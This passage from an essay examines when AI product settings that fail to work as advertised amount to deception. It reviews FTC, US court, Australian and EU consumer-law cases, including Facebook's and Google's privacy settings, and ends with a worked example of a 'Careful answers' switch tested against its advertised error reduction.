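Even that result wouldn't prove that anyone planned the failures. A company that watches its costs will quickly notice a bug that makes replies longer, but it may overlook one that makes them shorter. Over time, the bugs that save money will outlast the others. On the traditional view these bugs are still defects, but on the functional account some could become deceptive if they survive because users believe the controls work.

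The argument fails when a provider knows that a control is broken but keeps displaying it so that people will go on believing in it. It also fails when a provider advertises an effect it has never measured and has no opinion about, as Michael did with the bridge.

Large companies are harder to judge because their knowledge is spread among many people. An engineer may know that a switch does nothing while a colleague in marketing, who hasn't heard about the fault, writes a new advertisement for it. On the traditional view, neither deceives anyone, since the engineer makes no claim and the marketer believes the advertisement. The company could prevent this by sending every test result to the people who write its advertisements. If managers withhold the results from those people so that the advertisements can continue, the managers are deceiving customers through staff who believe what they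 write.

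## How consumer law treats controls that do not work

Consumer law can hold a company responsible for a misleading control even if nobody there meant to deceive anyone. Regulators look more at what the company told customers, and how customers would have understood it, than at which employee knew about the fault.

### The FTC's test for deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In a policy statement that it still applies, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception:

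- The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The matter is material, which means it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

US courts do not require the FTC to prove intent. A provider could therefore break the law because of a bug it does not know about, even though on the traditional philosophical view it has deceived nobody. Evidence of intent still makes a case easier to prove. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the company meant to convey it, and that a claim is material if the company knew or should have known it was false.

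The FTC treats offering a product for sale as an implied claim that it is fit for its purpose, so a company can mislead people without writing a false sentence. Accurate information elsewhere may not prevent this, because reasonable people often read the headline and skip the fine print. DeepSeek's note to developers that temperature has no effect would be a poor defence for an operator that sold a "wildness" slider to the public.

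A company can be liable for a claim that misleads only "a significant minority of reasonable consumers." If a claim has two reasonable meanings, the company is liable for the false one. It isn't liable for outlandish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also considers the audience, so it would judge a parental control as a reasonable parent would understand it, and a technical setting by what developers know.

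The FTC generally doesn't pursue vague or subjective claims, such as those about taste or feel, or exaggeration that nobody takes seriously. A claim that a setting makes an AI's personality "warmer" would therefore be harder to challenge than a claim about a filter. The FTC is also reluctant to act over inexpensive, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat business. That reason hardly applies to reasoning effort, which users can't easily judge.

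### Evidence before the claim

A company also needs evidence for an objective claim before publishing it. Under its policy on advertising evidence, the FTC (1984) treats advertising without a "reasonable basis" as a violation in itself. If an ad says "tests prove" a claim, the company must have tests that prove it. How much evidence is enough depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

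Evidence gathered later does not excuse a company that had none when it made the claim, though the FTC may decide not to pursue a claim that turns out to be true. A provider that advertises an error rate it never measured is therefore at risk even if the rate is correct. For many AI settings, sending a few thousand test requests costs little, and a false claim about a child's filter can do serious harm. Both facts support asking for more than one successful demonstration.

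An experiment on a control bears on each part of a case differently.

| Question | Useful evidence | How uncertainty matters |
|---|---|---|
| What did the label lead people to expect? | A survey of users who saw it | The survey's margin of error applies to the share who were misled |
| Was that expectation false? | The measured effect of the setting | The case is strong if the whole interval falls short of the promise |
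| Did it affect their choices? | An extra charge for the setting, or a survey that gives the true effect | A small shortfall may not change anyone's decision |
| Did the provider have a reasonable basis? | Its own tests from before the claim | A test too small to detect the promised effect is a weak basis |

If a test is inconclusive, with a confidence interval that includes both the promised effect and zero, a regulator will struggle to prove the promise false. But if that test was the only evidence the provider had when it made the promise, the regulator can argue that the provider lacked a reasonable basis for it.

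In an ordinary US civil case, a party must show that a fact is more likely true than not. Courts do not have to use the 5% false-alarm rate that is conventional in research, so a result that misses statistical significance can still count as evidence.

### Facebook's privacy settings

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a case about settings that allegedly did less than they appeared to. The Department of Justice alleged in its complaint that tens of millions of Americans had used privacy settings to share information only with friends. Developers could still collect that information if a friend used their app. Facebook promised to end this access but allegedly let dozens of developers keep it, some until June 2018.

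On this account, the settings limited what other people on Facebook could see but not what apps could collect. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) summarised another allegation, that Facebook overrode a control by keeping facial recognition switched on for about 60 million accounts while telling users that it would do so only if they asked.

These remain allegations because the penalty comes from a settlement, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), and no trial took place. The sum is a poor guide to what a company might pay for a broken AI setting, because the government accused Facebook of violating a 2012 order that already prohibited it from misrepresenting how far users could control their privacy. A company that the FTC accuses of deception for the first time usually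 faces an order to stop, not a civil penalty.

### Google's activity switch

A federal jury in San Francisco did decide a similar dispute about Google. Users who turned off a setting called Web & App Activity thought Google would stop saving what they did in other companies' apps. Google kept collecting the data but did not link it to their accounts. On 3 September 2025, the jury awarded $425.7 million, which Fortune (2025) calculated to be about $4 for each of 98 million phones.

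Google argued that its label was accurate because it said users could control what was saved "in your Google Account", so they should have understood that the switch didn't affect data kept elsewhere. The jury rejected this. *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) suggests that the reason may have been that users would have had to work out what Google was doing from what it didn't mention. The evidence included a survey commissioned by Google, in which people expected the switch to stop their activity from being saved. One Google employee had called the wording "very deceptive".

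The verdict was about privacy rather than consumer protection. MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026) explains that both successful claims required a reasonable expectation of privacy and highly offensive conduct by Google. The FTC would not have to prove either to show deception. The jury rejected a third claim, under a California law on computer data, and awarded no punitive damages.

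On 30 January 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to order Google to hand over a further $2.36 billion in alleged profits or to stop the practice. After the trial, Google had added a notice that it can collect data not associated with a user's account, whatever the user's settings. Seeborg reasoned that Google had broken the law by misrepresenting the collection, not by collecting the data, and that the new notice had corrected the misrepresentation.

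Google therefore solved its legal problem by changing the description, and the switch did no more than before. The provider of a weak AI setting might also have the choice of fixing it or describing it accurately. With an accurate description, new customers would at least know what the setting does, but existing customers still wouldn't have the feature they thought they had.

In August 2026, Judge Seeborg denied both Google's request to overturn the verdict and the users' request for a new trial, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). Google had cited a ruling that cleared Microsoft over similar data collection. Seeborg replied that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading anyone, according to Drecksler's *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026). Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September,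 MediaPost reports in *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026), so a higher court could still reverse the result.

### Location History in Australia

The same Google setting was at issue in an Australian case, this time under consumer law. On Android phones, the Location History setting was off by default. Web & App Activity was on by default and also let Google keep location data linked to a user's account. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) argued that people who saw that Location History was off would think Google was not keeping their location.

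In April 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that Google had misled some users when they set up a phone, when they turned Location History off, and when they looked at the Web & App Activity screen. Google argued that users would have read enough to understand. According to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge accepted that some would have, but not that everyone would have been so "extremely careful and attentive". The court only needed to find that some users were likely to be misled. The ACCC did not prove all of its allegations.

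Google and the ACCC later agreed on a penalty of A$60 million, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 4)* (2022). Of this, A$40 million was for the Web & App Activity screens, which users of about 1.3 million accounts may have seen. For the other two situations, the ACCC estimated 76,000 and 57,000. Nobody could establish how many people had been misled, and the ACCC did not claim that Google had broken the law deliberately.

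Google's Australian subsidiary had not written the screens, but it also broke the law because it appeared to endorse them by selling Google's Pixel phones. The court did not penalise it separately. By similar reasoning, an operator that repeats a provider's false description of an AI setting could be liable even if it believed the description.

Regulators can also lose such cases. In December 2022, the judge in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (Yates, 2022) rejected the regulator's claim that Google had misled account holders with a notice asking them to agree to changes in their settings.

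### European Union rules

The main EU law on misleading claims is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Article 6 covers false information, such as false claims about a product's benefits or the results to expect from it. It also covers presentations that deceive people even though every fact is correct. In either case, the practice counts as misleading only if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as buying a subscription. Article 7 covers leaving out important information.

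The directive also resembles the FTC's rules in other ways. A court can stop a misleading practice without proof that the trader was dishonest or careless. It can also ask the trader for evidence of a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. But the directive's benchmark is an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant, which may make it harder to act when a label misleads only a minority. Clearly identifiable vulnerable groups, such as children, get more protection. Businesses that buy access to a model must rely on other laws.

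Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it applies only to online platforms, which store users' content and make it available to the public. A social network like X is a platform, but a chatbot that answers one person in private probably isn't. Small companies are mostly exempt. The article doesn't apply to practices covered by the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law, so if a company sells consumers a "strict" filter that doesn't filter anything, the directive probably applies instead.

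The European Commission has nevertheless used Article 25 against a misleading label. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly because the blue checkmark for "verified" accounts deceived users. Anyone could pay for the checkmark, and X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account. The rest of the fine was for failings in X's advertising records and in researchers' access to data.

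The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns and other practices that existing consumer law handles poorly. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it, so the 2005 directive remains the most important law for AI settings.

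### Actions against AI companies

Several US authorities have questioned companies' promises about AI safeguards, but most of the cases have settled or are still at an early stage.

Two FTC cases settled without a trial, and the first directly concerned an advertised safeguard. In July 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney accused NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of falsely claiming that its AI moderation filtered out bullying. The company agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to under-18s. In 2025, the FTC settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text, when guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

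In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test for harm to children. The orders were for an industry study, which the FTC can conduct without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. A month earlier, Texas had begun investigating whether Meta and Character.AI misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, alleging among other things that the company had misled the public about its product's safety for children.

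In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Subpoenas are demands for evidence and don't show that either company misled anyone.

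### A setting that works half as well as advertised

Suppose a chatbot has a "Careful answers" switch that costs $5 a month and is advertised to reduce factual errors by 40%. In tests, the error rate falls from 20% to 16%, a reduction of only 20%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of replies tested. The intervals below assume that the replies are independent.

| Replies at each setting | Errors with the switch off | Errors with the switch on | Reduction in errors | 95% interval |
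|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 32 | 20% | 22% more errors to 47% fewer |
| 4,000 | 800 | 640 | 20% | 12% to 27% fewer |

The larger test is strong evidence that the promise is false, because even the best value in its interval is well short of 40%. The smaller test's interval includes 40%. But if that test was the provider's only evidence when it launched the switch, the provider had little basis for advertising 40%, since its own best estimate was half that.

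Under the FTC's rules, the promise would probably be deceptive. It is an express claim about how well the product works, which the FTC presumes to be material, and the $5 charge suggests that the switch matters to customers. A differently worded promise about the same switch might not be deceptive.

| The switch is advertised as | Likely result under the FTC's test |
|---|---|
| "40% fewer errors" | Deceptive, because the figure is false |
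| "Far fewer errors" | Depends on what reasonable users expect "far fewer" to mean |
| "Checks every answer twice" | True if it does, but still deceptive if reasonable users expect a much bigger improvement |
| "Our most thoughtful mode" | Probably too vague to pursue |

A survey could help with the second and third versions. If 30% of users expected errors to fall by at least 40%, the FTC could argue that they were a significant minority. The provider could argue that 30% was too few, since the FTC's policy statement gives no percentage, or that those users were unreasonable.

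The average could also come from a setting that works fully in one area and not at all in another. If the switch cut errors by 40% on medical questions and did nothing on legal ones, a test with equal numbers of each and equal starting error rates would still show a 20% reduction. In 1965 the FTC faced a comparable claim about a remedy for tiredness that helped only the small minority whose tiredness came from a lack of iron, and it treated that limit as material. A lawyer who paid for "Careful answers" would have a similar complaint.

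Deciding how much customers should get back is harder. A control with half its advertised effect isn't always worth half as much, so refunding half the price may not be right. A parent might pay nothing for a filter that lets through half of what it should block. Estimates of what customers are owed for a misdescribed setting can also differ widely. In the Google trial, the users asked for $31.15 billion, or about $318 per phone, and the jury awarded about $4 per phone.

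The law is least settled on how large a shortfall has to be to break the law. In the Facebook and Google cases, the question was whether a company had collected certain data, which its own records could show. None of those courts had to decide how far a setting's average effect could fall below what customers expected. Workado's case came closer to that question, but it settled, so no court tested the accuracy figures or the FTC's reading of the advertisement.

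The FTC's 1984 policy does not specify how often a company must retest a product that keeps changing. The "Careful answers" switch might cut errors by 40% when it is first advertised, but by only 20% after the provider changes the model. The provider had a reasonable basis for its original claim, but it repeats that claim to every new customer. A provider that keeps the old figure without checking it against the new model would take a legal risk, and one that has already seen the lower result would find the claim very hard to defend.
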